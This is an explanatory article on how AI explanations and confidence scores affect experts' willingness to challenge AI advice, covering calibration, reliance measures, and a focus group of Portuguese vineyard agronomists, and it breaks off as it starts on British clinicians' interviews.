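# How confident AI advice and unfamiliar cases weaken expert scrutiny

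## Explanations, confidence scores and the ability to challenge advice

AI decision support is software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation about a particular case. It might suggest a category for a mammogram to a radiologist, suggest a likely diagnosis for a photographed lesion to a dermatologist, or warn an agronomist about disease in a row of vines. These professionals are expert users, meaning that they are trained in their field and remain responsible for the decision. The advice is sometimes wrong, so the arrangement depends on expert users noticing the errors and acting on them.

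Developers often display other information alongside an AI system's answer. A confidence score is the probability a system displays that its output is correct. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Feature importance ranks inputs, such as age or blood pressure, by their influence. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as a $200 higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Systems built on language models can add a written rationale and citations. All of these count as explanations here, even if they explain very little.

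Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace AI explanations back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. MYCIN worked from rules that people had written, so it could display the rules behind a conclusion. Modern neural networks have no such rules, so many explanation methods use a second algorithm to examine the model's behaviour and produce a simplified account of it. That account can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit system whose explanation cites "employment stability", a factor the model never used. They also describe a common feature-importance method that identifies different features as important when it is run twice on the same case with different random seeds.

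Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations: to make people more willing to adopt a system, to justify individual decisions, to reveal faulty reasoning in time to correct it, to improve the model, and to let everyone involved learn. Winning acceptance can conflict with exposing errors, because a display that makes a system look competent will raise acceptance whether or not the system is right about the case at hand. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because nothing in the explanation contradicts the doctor's own understanding of the case, although the model itself works quite differently.

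Accurate explanations can also mislead when readers infer more than they show. In the experiments reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants could often correctly read what an explanation showed explicitly, but they went wrong when they wanted to know something it didn't cover and filled the gap with their own assumptions. An earlier study cited in the paper found users treating the feature importance for one case as a description of how the whole model behaves. A doctor who sees "age" ranked as the most important feature for one patient might likewise conclude that the system always gives age great weight.

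### Explainability pitfalls and dark patterns

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for unanticipated and unintended negative effects of AI explanations. These effects can lead users to act against their own interests, align users' decisions with a third party's, or exploit users' mental shortcuts. Examples include misplaced trust and over-reliance on a particular form of explanation. The journal version, *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), keeps the core of the definition but clarifies that the pitfalls are the downstream harms of adding explanations, not the explanations themselves. If a radiologist were given a heatmap, for example, the pitfall would be a habit of no longer looking outside the coloured area.

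A dark pattern, by contrast, is a design intended to steer users against their own interests. The term comes from website and app design. In explainable AI, the standard example is the placebic explanation, a text with no justifying content that a designer includes to raise trust.

Intention separates a pitfall from a dark pattern, and it is hard to observe from outside. It is even harder to judge because, in the 2024 version, Ehsan and Riedl allow that the intention behind a dark pattern can also emerge from perverse incentives, such as a company's preference for growth and adoption over responsible stewardship. A vendor might add a percentage to each diagnosis because hospitals like percentages, with no idea that doctors will stop checking. That is a pitfall, but it becomes a dark pattern if the vendor finds out and keeps the percentage because it sells, though the user is no better off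 in either case. Ehsan and Riedl likewise say that anyone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by setting the trap intentionally.

The distinction matters more for the remedy. An investigator can look for the people behind a deception and for their motives. A pitfall appears only when people respond to an explanation in ways its designers did not expect, so designers have to test with users to find it. Ehsan and Riedl insist that good intentions do not excuse designers from that work. They also concede that a pitfall does not always lead to harm, and that nobody can yet predict when, how or why a given explanation will cause it. This is a weakness of the concept, which describes a type of harm after the fact but does not tell a designer which explanation to leave out. Other researchers have still adopted it. The call for papers for a 2026 workshop, MIRAGE (*Misleading Impacts Resulting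 from AI Generated Explanations*), is based on the same pair of terms and also invites evidence that explanations have no effect.

### Three robots and a page of numbers

Ehsan and Riedl drew the concept from one experiment, which *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reports in full. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a protective dome on another planet. Their food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Only autonomous robots could fetch it, and the participants could watch the robots on video but not control them.

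Three robots ran on the same learning algorithm and performed the same sequence of actions, differing only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary English. Another announced its moves without giving reasons, in sentences such as "I will move right". The last displayed only Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring from the current situation, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Participants did not know that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. Even if every number had been labelled, they would have learned little about the robot's reasons, since Q-values rank the available actions but contain no information on why one ranks above another.

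Ehsan and colleagues recruited an AI group of 96 undergraduates from an AI course at a large American public university, and a second group of 83 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The students had already taken exams on topics such as reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots. Everyone watched six videos, in which the robots sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence and friendliness, on how confident they were that each robot could do the task, and on how willing they were to give it a second chance. They justified each ranking in writing.

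The robot that gave reasons did best overall, and the numbers robot did worst. Intelligence was the exception. The students found the robot that announced its moves easier to understand than the numbers robot, but ranked the numbers robot as more intelligent. The crowd workers preferred the announcing robot to the numbers robot on the four other dimensions, but showed no detectable preference among the three robots on intelligence.

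Many students explained in their written answers that they took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm, and the algorithm as a sign of logic. One wrote that math had "an aura of intelligence". They also thought the numbers would help diagnose faults, even when they could not understand them at the time. A few guessed correctly what the numbers were. Some crowd workers instead reasoned that because the display was incomprehensible, something clever must have produced it. One participant could not understand the output and for that reason "deemed it to be intelligent". The students were right that an algorithm produced the numbers, but the other two robots used the same algorithm, so the numbers were no reason to think one robot smarter than the others.

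Ehsan and Riedl's later account goes somewhat further than the data. They write that the students voted the least understandable robot more intelligent, but the students ranked it above only the announcing robot and below the robot that gave reasons. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues point out that they could not randomly assign people to have an AI background, and that the groups may have differed in other ways, such as their familiarity with technology. Most importantly, the participants ranked their impressions and never had to accept or reject advice, so the experiment is evidence of misplaced esteem and only indirectly of over-reliance.

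People thought more highly of a system when it showed numbers they could not interpret, even if they had technical training. The students were trained in AI, however, whereas a doctor or an agronomist usually knows the subject of the decision but not how the system works. The remedies Ehsan and Riedl propose include "seamful" explanations, which deliberately reveal a system's imperfections.

### What a confidence score means

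A confidence score is also a number on a screen, but it has a definite meaning that somebody can test. The test is calibration, the match between a system's scores and how often it is right at each score. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p*,

P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

A system is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a score of *p*, the share it gets right is also *p*. Suppose a system gives its diagnoses of 200 skin lesions a score of 90%. If 180 of the diagnoses are correct, the system is calibrated at that score. If only 150 are correct, its accuracy is 75%, and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

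Calibration is measured across a whole collection of cases, so a well-calibrated score can still be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. Say that 180 of those 200 lesions are of common types and 20 are of a rare type. The system gets 171 of the common ones right (95%) and 9 of the rare ones (45%). That is 180 out of 200, so the score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, even though it is twice the system's accuracy on the rare type. An experienced dermatologist might sense that a rare lesion is unusual and discount the score. A doctor who has never seen the disease has less basis for doing so, and the screen shows 90% for common and rare types alike.

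A calibrated score can also be useless for telling a system's good answers from its bad ones. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time is calibrated if it attaches "70%" to every answer. People also interpret these scores differently. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in a company where business analysts took an accuracy score as a general mark, good or bad, while data scientists interpreted it in terms of different types of error.

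### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still accept the adviser's proposal as the best one available. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking or despite contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor with this tendency over-relies only when the advice they accept is wrong.

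Researchers often assess whether people rely on AI advice appropriately by counting correct final decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 measured accuracy, making it the most common measure. A somewhat finer method counts how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this method cannot show whether the advice influenced the decision, since a doctor and a system may reach the same diagnosis independently.

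Their solution is to record a first decision. The participant judges the case alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases in which the advice merely confirmed the first answer, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
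- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

A value of 1 on both would mean the user always followed the advice when it would help and never when it would hurt. Low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and low RSR indicates over-reliance.

In an invented example, two doctors each judge whether the same twenty scans show a disease, and their first answers are identical. One doctor then sees only an AI system's advice, while the other sees the same advice with a heatmap and a confidence score.

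| Doctor's first answer | AI advice | Scans | Finally right, bare advice | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| wrong | right | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| right | wrong | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All scans** | | **20** | **14** | **14** |

Each doctor was right on 13 scans (65%) alone and 14 (70%) with the AI. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see a small improvement and no difference between the displays. But the doctor with the bare advice had a RAIR of 1/5 (20%) and an RSR of 5/5 (100%), while the doctor with the explanation had a RAIR of 4/5 (80%) and an RSR of 2/5 (40%). Compared with the bare advice, the explanation led to correct final readings for three more patients, but wrong ones for three others whose scans the doctor had first read correctly. If those three errors are missed early cancers and the three corrections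 are of false alarms, the explanation makes the outcome worse even though accuracy is the same.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an accuracy measure for only the cases where the user's first answer and the advice differ, but this does not distinguish the two doctors, who both score 6 out of 10. The paper also defines a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. It is 10% for the bare advice and 70% for the advice with an explanation. These figures show that the advice with an explanation is more persuasive, but not whether it persuades users in the right cases.

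Results from real experiments vary. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with half of the advice wrong by design. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced it, RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, while RSR changed little, from 72% to 69%. On these figures, the explanation reduced under-reliance without a detectable increase in over-reliance, though the rise in RAIR was barely statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results closer to the invented table. Explanations that included examples were associated with higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, and with lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the fall in RSR could have been anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

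The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests how explanations can improve people's average performance without improving their judgement. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. Yet their effect on how readily people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If people follow a mostly correct system somewhat more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, they will do better on average without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

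These measures have two limits when professionals face unfamiliar cases. RSR covers only cases in which the user started with the right answer. An expert who knows little about a disease will start with few right answers, so a high RSR may be based on only a handful of cases. The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the system were both wrong at the start, which are the ones where another test or a colleague's opinion would help most. In addition, the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so those results don't directly show what working professionals do. Some of the evidence on professionals comes from interviews and group discussions, including a focus group of agronomists and students in a Portuguese vineyard region.

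### Two forms of contestability

Contestability is people's ability to question, probe and, where needed, override a system's outputs. It is easy to give people this ability formally, but they may not use it. The doctor with an RSR of 40% in the table had full authority to keep all five right answers but gave up three.

Contesting AI advice means different things for the people who use it and the people it affects. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, call the first group decision makers, such as physicians, and the second decision subjects, such as patients. A physician contests a recommendation by refusing or questioning it before acting on it. Physicians need grounds for thinking the system is wrong in the case at hand. They also need to know how accepting or rejecting its advice would affect their own liability, and what they can use to argue on a patient's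 behalf, for example against an insurer that refuses to pay. Mansi and colleagues describe such decision makers as buffers between the AI's recommendations and more vulnerable people.

The affected person usually becomes involved later. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as a layperson's ability to have an unfavourable past decision altered. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) turns this into a practical test of whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. This requires notice, a procedure, a reviewer with access to the record, and the power to revoke the decision, but the person does not need to understand a heatmap.

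An explanation that suits one of these people may be of little use to the other. Mansi and colleagues note that companies have a commercial reason to build helpful explanations for the physicians who use their systems, but not for patients. An explanation that reaches patients may therefore be a pitfall or a dark pattern. Human involvement can even make the affected person's task harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that when a doctor has the final say, the patient has to find out both what the model did and how the doctor used its recommendation.

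Explanations may be weak evidence that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for contesting a decision in four levels. The strongest is that the decision gets the facts wrong, as when a teacher penalises a student for cheating when the student did not cheat. The second is that the decision misjudges what the available information warrants. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, can support only the two weaker levels. The stronger two need other evidence, such as disagreement between equally good models about the case. The argument is about people affected by decisions, but a version of it applies to professionals. A heatmap centred on the wrong part of an image gives a doctor a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but finding the right diagnosis might require other evidence, such as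 a biopsy.

The focus here is mainly on professionals who can override the system. If a doctor overrules a wrong recommendation in time, the patient doesn't need to contest it. The patient's or applicant's right to have a decision revoked is relevant where it overlaps with the professional's power to override, especially in questions of liability and law.

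## A focus group of agronomists and students in a Portuguese vineyard region

An agronomist who receives a disease alert can usually drive to the vineyard and look at the vines. This provides independent evidence for checking the system's answer, which many professionals lack. In *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls*, Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026) asked what agronomists would do if what they saw conflicted with the system's answer. They presented the work in March 2026 at MIRAGE, the workshop on misleading explanations.

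The researchers and a local viticulture partner brought together four senior agronomists and nine students who worked on digital agriculture projects. None had used explainable AI in their daily work, so the group discussed imagined systems. The researchers asked the participants seven "what if" questions and had them justify their answers, describe how they would act in practice and say what evidence would change their minds. They chose imagined cases partly to encourage candour, because the pressure to keep the crop healthy in a real vineyard might stop an agronomist from admitting to self-doubt.

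| | Imagined situation | What the researchers wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system detects mildew and shows a heatmap, but the vines in the field have no symptoms | Whether users reject a visual explanation that conflicts with what they see |
| 2 | The system diagnoses a rare disease that the user has little experience of | Whether a system that seems to know a lot gains authority over people who know little |
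| 3 | The system identifies a pest with a confidence score of 95%, but an inspection finds no symptoms | Whether a precise number makes users doubt their own eyes |
| 4 | New winegrowers use automated explanations for five years | Whether participants expect field skills to decline, or expect the tool to teach |
| 5 | The system recommends treatment at 18°C but would not at 20°C | Whether users prefer to see such counterfactuals or to have to confirm the data by hand |
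| 6 | The system is right about one vineyard, then issues an identical alert for another | Whether an earlier success makes users check less |
| 7 | A language model writes a fluent explanation of the risk | Whether good prose makes a claim seem better founded |

Two researchers then coded the transcripts inductively, looking for recurring patterns instead of using categories fixed in advance. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, and ended up with five themes. They support these with quotations but give no counts, so a theme might reflect the view of most participants or of two or three. The answers were also not independent, because participants could hear one another.

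### Familiar mildew and rare diseases

The agronomists had little trouble with the mildew question because they knew the disease. If the system showed a heatmap but the vines looked healthy, they would trust their own inspection over the system. One said that, after finding nothing in the field, "I would say the explanation failed".

The agronomists were less sure of themselves with a disease they rarely saw. One of them, thinking of an unfamiliar crop, said, "I would have a higher tendency, perhaps, to trust the machine." Porfírio and colleagues call this pattern situational vulnerability. An expert's willingness to challenge a system depends on the case, and expertise may protect agronomists only until a problem makes them feel like juniors. They can then treat the system's explanation as authoritative, even if nobody designed it to be.

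The idea is plausible, but the two questions differ in more than familiarity. In the mildew question, the agronomist has inspected the vines and found nothing. The rare disease question includes no inspection or other contrary evidence, so participants had less basis for contesting the diagnosis. A fairer comparison would have included an inspection that found nothing in both questions.

Trusting the system more on a rare disease is also not obviously a mistake, since people who know little about a subject have good reason to rely on a better source. Whether the system is a better source depends partly on where the disease is rare. A disease that is new to an agronomist in Portugal may be common in another country, and the system might have been trained on thousands of pictures of it. If the disease is rare everywhere, the system may have been trained on hardly any.

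Training on thousands of pictures does not guarantee that a model will recognize diseases in the field. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 leaf photographs taken in laboratory conditions against uniform backgrounds. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The model scored 98.91% for diseases on PlantVillage photographs it had not seen before, but 11.46% on PlantDoc, a collection of field images from India with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. When they trained on six collections from three continents, including part of PlantDoc, the PlantDoc score rose only to 37.93%.

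An agronomist who has never seen the disease would have little chance of noticing errors on that scale. Porfírio and colleagues suggest that systems should help users recognise when their own uncertainty is high, for example by showing a prediction alongside past cases and the sensitivity of the local grape variety.

### A score of 95% and a clean inspection

Both agronomists and students said that a confidence score of 95% could make them doubt themselves and scrutinise the system less, even though in the scenario they had inspected the vines and found no symptoms. One expert said, "Even having experience, I will doubt myself". Porfírio and colleagues interpret this as a possible explainability pitfall, in which people treat a precise number as authoritative and feel that disagreeing with it is illegitimate.

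The wording of the question may have helped produce the answer. The researchers asked whether the score would "act as an authority that makes you doubt your own vision", which states the hypothesis, so participants only had to agree. The scenario also left out two facts an agronomist would need to decide whether the doubt was justified: how often the system is right when it gives a score of 95%, and how often the pest is present without visible symptoms.

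Flavescence dorée, one of the most damaging vine diseases in Europe, can take a year or more to show on an infected vine, which can infect its neighbours in the meantime, according to *Multi-annual spectral data of Chardonnay grapevine leaves presenting yellows diseases*. Esca, a disease of the vine's wood, can show on the leaves in one year and not in another. *Factors Involved on Tiger-Stripe Foliar Symptom Expression of Esca of Grapevine* could identify diseased vines without symptoms only because it used records of the same vineyard from 25 consecutive seasons. A clean inspection may therefore be only weak evidence against disease.

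Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a vine is infected given the alert alone, and *h* the share of infected vines on which an inspection finds nothing. If healthy vines always look healthy, then

P(infected | clean inspection) = *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the pest is an infection and 30% of infected vines show no symptoms, so *h* = 0.3. The system issues 1,000 alerts, each with a score of 95%, and an agronomist inspects the vine every time. If the score is calibrated, 950 of the vines are infected. If the system is overconfident about this pest and is right only 60% of the time, 600 are infected.

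| Out of 1,000 alerts with a score of 95% | Right 95% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Infected vines | 950 | 600 |
| Infected vines without symptoms | 285 | 180 |
| Healthy vines | 50 | 400 |
| Clean inspections | 335 | 580 |
| **Chance of infection after a clean inspection** | **285/335 = 85%** | **180/580 = 31%** |

If the score is calibrated, the agronomist is right to doubt the clean inspection. It lowers the chance of infection from 95% to 85%, so the vine is still probably diseased. The agronomist didn't overlook anything, because there was nothing to see, but it would be a mistake to conclude from healthy-looking leaves that the vine is healthy. In the other version, with the same score and the same clean inspection, the agronomist should think that the vine is probably fine. With these assumptions, infection remains more likely than not after a clean inspection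 if the system is right more than about 77% of the time.

So the participants' self-doubt may be reasonable. The danger is that they can't tell which version they are in, because the screen shows 95% in both. An agronomist who considers the two versions equally likely before visiting the vineyard should afterward put the chance of infection at about 51%. That justifies sending a sample to a laboratory, but not obeying or dismissing the system.

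In the example, about a third of inspections come back clean if the score is calibrated, and well over half do if it isn't. One clean inspection reveals little, but an agronomist who recorded the inspection results for several dozen alerts might begin to tell whether the score is calibrated, if the share of hidden infections was roughly known.

The result also depends on the assumption that the system detects symptomless infections as readily as visible ones, which may be true of some systems. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Grapevine Research* describes an experiment with hyperspectral imaging, which records light in many narrow bands, including some that people cannot see. It identified leaves infected with leafroll, a viral disease, before they had symptoms, with an accuracy between 67% and 90%. But a system that works from ordinary photographs depends largely on the same signs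 as the agronomist, so a careful inspection that finds nothing is strong evidence against its alert. Suppose the inspection would miss only 5% of the infections that such a system flags. The chance of infection after a clean inspection is then 49% if the score is calibrated and 7% if the system is right 60% of the time. An agronomist therefore needs to know what kind of data the system uses, which a bare percentage doesn't show, before deciding how far to doubt a clean inspection.

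### Why the number alone cannot settle it

The overconfident version of the example is plausible. Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*, trained two models on a public collection of grape leaf images and tested them on 500 photographs the researchers had taken in vineyards in the Black Sea region of Turkey. The models only had to separate diseased leaves from healthy ones, and the researchers had excluded leaves with ambiguous symptoms. With the best-balanced method, the models were right 74% and 72% of the time. The average gap between their raw confidence and their accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, was 29 percentage points for one model and 31 for the other.

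Ergün and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the confidence scores without changing any diagnosis. The gap fell to about 4 points for both models, even though the researchers had chosen the constant without using any of the new photographs. Developers can therefore sometimes correct the scores with little effort. But a small average gap can still hide bad scores for a rare disease, as in the earlier skin lesion example, and an agronomist looking at a screen cannot tell whether anyone has made the correction.

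Even a system with good calibration figures can make confident mistakes. *CropCop*, a model for recognising plant health problems in 120 categories, had an expected calibration error of only 1.58% on its own test images, but it made 82 wrong predictions with a confidence above 95%, 18 of them above 99% (*CropCop*, 2026). According to the paper, the calibration figures apply to the fixed collection of images and not to new conditions.

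Satellite mapping is a clearer example of scores that stay high while accuracy falls sharply. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a published model that identifies crops from three satellite images taken at different times in the season. They ran it unchanged, as an ordinary user would, on 37 sites in 12 countries. The model was trained on American fields, and its average accuracy fell from 65% at the US sites to 40% in Europe.

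To find out why, the researchers kept the location the same and changed only the dates of the images. When the dates did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but the confidence scores remained high. The calibration error grew in seven of eight such comparisons, and the model confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene. The user is in much the same position as the agronomist with the 95% score, although the task is not disease diagnosis. Kolluru and colleagues conclude that users cannot tell from the ordinary score whether the images match the local season.

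A different measure did detect the problem. The researchers ran the model repeatedly on the same images, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the uncertainty in the combined results, which rose in all eight comparisons. A system can therefore contain some information about its own unreliability that the displayed percentage omits. Porfírio and colleagues propose replacing standalone percentages with historical baselines or visual counterfactuals, so that users compare the output with the physical vineyard before they decide. In the illustrative example, the most useful baseline would be how often earlier 95% alerts for the same pest in the same region had been correct.

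### Answering to the farmer

The agronomists said they would go on checking because the farmers they work for would blame them if something went wrong. In that situation, one expert said, "the farmer will scream at the machine and the machine does not care". Porfírio and colleagues call being answerable to farmers a social firewall, because it may keep agronomists scrutinising a system however persuasive its explanations become. This accountability covers reputation and the relationship with the farmer as well as legal liability.

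The participants doubted that the effect would last. When asked about an alert for a second vineyard after a correct one for the first, they said they would feel obliged to check every alert during the first year. After that, they might become less vigilant if the recommendations had been accurate. They were predicting how they would behave with a system they had never used, and Porfírio and colleagues treat this loss of vigilance as an anticipated risk and regard the social firewall as a safeguard that probably needs support from the system's design.

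It is reasonable for an agronomist to check alerts less often after a year of accurate ones, because if the system is right 95% of the time, 95 of every 100 trips to check will change nothing. But a good first year is evidence only of how the system performs in that year's conditions. A new disease, a new grape variety or an unusually early spring could bring back the problem that Kolluru's group found in the satellite model, and by then the agronomist may have stopped making the trips that would reveal it.

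A much larger study, led by Virginia Tech and the University of Vermont, found a similar tension between checking and convenience among more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America. The advisers evaluated hypothetical AI tools that differed in features such as cost, accuracy and data requirements. They wanted to be able to edit recommendations and verify them in the field, but they also preferred tools with fewer manual inputs to more accurate ones that required extensive data collection on the farm. Field verification is also manual work, so professionals may want the option to check and still use it less over time.

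Accountability also made the participants more willing to tolerate false alarms than to risk missing a disease. They said that a missed disease would have worse social consequences for them than an unnecessary alert, because the damage to the crop and to their reputation would be visible. Porfírio and colleagues expect this tolerance to have a limit, because too many false alarms would make people stop relying on the system.

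This preference weakens the social firewall in the case of the 95% score. An agronomist who fears missing a disease has a strong motive to double-check an all-clear, but a much weaker one to reject an alarm. If the 95% alert is wrong, fear of the farmer's anger may push the agronomist towards accepting it. All the detections and alerts in the seven questions were alarms, and the researchers never asked what the agronomists would do if the system found nothing in a vineyard that worried them.

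Accepting it may still be the right decision, depending on what it costs to act. Suppose that treating a plot costs €100 and always works, and that an untreated infection costs €1,000. Treatment is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of infection is above 10%. Both results in the earlier table, 85% and 31%, are far above that, so the agronomist should treat the plot in either case and doesn't need to know whether the score is calibrated. But if the system is right only 60% of the time, treating after every clean inspection means wasting treatment on 400 healthy plots to reach 180 infected ones.

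The conclusion changes if acting is expensive. There is no preventive treatment for flavescence dorée, and growers commonly pull out the vines in which they detect it, so a false alarm can lead them to destroy a healthy vine. If acting costs €500 and an infection €1,000, the threshold rises to 50%. The agronomist should then act only if the score is calibrated.

### Fluent text and the "clinical eye"

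A written explanation had nearly the opposite effect to the score. The researchers read out the beginning of a text that a language model might produce: "Cross-analysis of humidity and temperature indicates ideal conditions..." Several reactions, especially from students, were suspicious, although the researchers had expected such fluent prose to inspire unearned trust. One student thought that the more articulate a system had to be, "the more it might start making things up".

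Oddly, a percentage made people doubt themselves, while a well-written sentence made them doubt the system. The focus group doesn't establish why, but past experience with AI errors may explain the difference. Students have probably read plenty of confident nonsense from chatbots, and nobody in the group had worked with a disease detector that displayed a score and then turned out to be wrong. If so, their suspicion is tied to the kind of error they have seen and may not carry over to other formats. The sentence also deserved some suspicion for its content, because ideal conditions for a disease make it more likely but don't show that any particular vine has it.

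Porfírio and colleagues think the suspicion may not last. They worry that an agronomist who converses with an articulate system might be persuaded by its tone and accept a flawed recommendation without checking it in the field.

The experts also thought that different people needed different explanations. A short written summary might be enough for a farmer, whereas agronomists would need validation data to scrutinise the system professionally. But the farmer bears the financial risk, and a summary that leaves out the uncertainty could mislead them. Porfírio and colleagues see this as a possible pitfall, or a dark pattern if the omission is deliberate.

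The last theme was the agronomists' fear that the next generation would lose some of the "clinical eye", the ability to recognise a disease by looking at the plant. One of them said that future practitioners will grow up with these tools and "might not need to depend so much on their own eye". Some students described a tendency to accept automated explanations without checking them by hand. But the students were also the most suspicious of fluent text, and one of them proposed random field checks as a remedy, so the group does not divide neatly into vigilant experts and passive novices. The students were still in training, so their habits may be those of beginners in any period, and a single discussion cannot separate the effect of generation from that of inexperience.

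If the agronomists are right, though, deskilling would make situational vulnerability worse. How familiar a disease is depends on how often a person has seen and diagnosed it. An agronomist who has spent ten years confirming a system's answers may have made few diagnoses unaided, so more diseases would be unfamiliar to them, possibly including the mildew that experts now judge confidently.

### What agronomists did with wrong diagnoses

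Porfírio and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what participants said they would do and did not observe their behaviour, and that exhaustion, lack of time or repeated alerts could change what agronomists do in a real vineyard. Experts may also overstate their independence in front of students and colleagues.

Sequeira's (2025) dissertation, *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming*, which Santos and Madeira supervised, contains a small amount of evidence on behaviour. Sequeira tested a prototype with nine agricultural professionals, who had an average of 7.3 years of experience and were mostly agronomists or agricultural engineers. In remote sessions, they uploaded photographs of a grape leaf, a potato leaf and an apple leaf and received a diagnosis for each. One diagnosis came with no explanation, another with a heatmap, and another with a reference picture of a similar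 leaf with the same disease. Some diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

Nobody rejected a wrong diagnosis when it came with no explanation or with a heatmap, but 33% did when it came with the reference picture. Average confidence in the decision was 5.1 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.6 with the heatmap and 5.9 with the reference picture. Participants were slightly more confident with the heatmap than without an explanation but no better at detecting errors, and one mistook the heatmap for a map of temperatures.

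In the focus group, by contrast, an agronomist was ready to declare a heatmap wrong. But in that scenario the agronomist had been to the vineyard, whereas Sequeira's participants had only a photograph. Seven of the nine worked mainly with vines, so the potato and apple leaves may have been less familiar to them. A third of the participants is only three people, and Sequeira warns that the study did not systematically measure how well participants detected errors. Still, the result suggests that an agronomist's readiness to overrule a heatmap may depend on being able to inspect the plants in person.

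Porfírio, Santos and Madeira draw a similar conclusion in *From Explanation to Action* (2026), published shortly after the focus group. Their study of nine agronomists may be based on the same sessions. They suggest that abstract heatmaps can reinforce automation bias by obscuring the biological evidence, while example pictures seemed to help the agronomists examine the plant as they normally would.

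### The planned experiments

The focus group cannot isolate the effect of the confidence score. The heatmap was paired with mildew, the percentage with a pest, and the fluent text with a weather risk, so a difference in the answers might be due to the format or to the problem. Porfírio and colleagues caution against a causal comparison for this reason. They add that 95% is a very high score, and that people might respond differently to a more ambiguous one, such as 72%. All 13 participants came from one wine region, and agronomists elsewhere may have a different relationship with farmers.

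The researchers plan to separate these influences by presenting the same diagnostic case with a text, a picture or a number, and by varying the confidence from moderate to high. They also want to test whether the social firewall still works in realistic simulations with heavy workloads and financial consequences. Separate research would examine how someone could deliberately use assertive language or simplified figures to get past professional scrutiny. The three researchers are also working on Instituto Politécnico de Setúbal's *VineSentinel*, a vineyard decision-support platform with a mobile app, which might eventually provide a more natural setting.

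The Bayesian example suggests that the experimenters should also vary how often the score is right and how often the disease is hidden, and tell some participants these rates. Varying only the format and size of the score would show what makes agronomists defer to it, but not whether deferring is a mistake. An agronomist who defers to a 95% score after learning that such scores are right 60% of the time is over-relying on the system in a way the focus group could not show.

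## What clinicians and data scientists say in interviews

The vineyard agronomists expected to overrule a system about mildew but rely on it for a disease they rarely saw. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, found what looks like the opposite among British health professionals. Those who hesitated to trust a system were most wary when it suggested something unfamiliar.

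Cooper and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the West Midlands: 11 general practitioners (GPs), two trainee GPs, three nurse practitioners, two pharmacists and two geriatricians. Eighteen had little or no experience of AI in health care. The interviews were about a tool under development that would search health records for the best treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Clinical guidelines mostly cover one condition at a time, so they help less with these patients.

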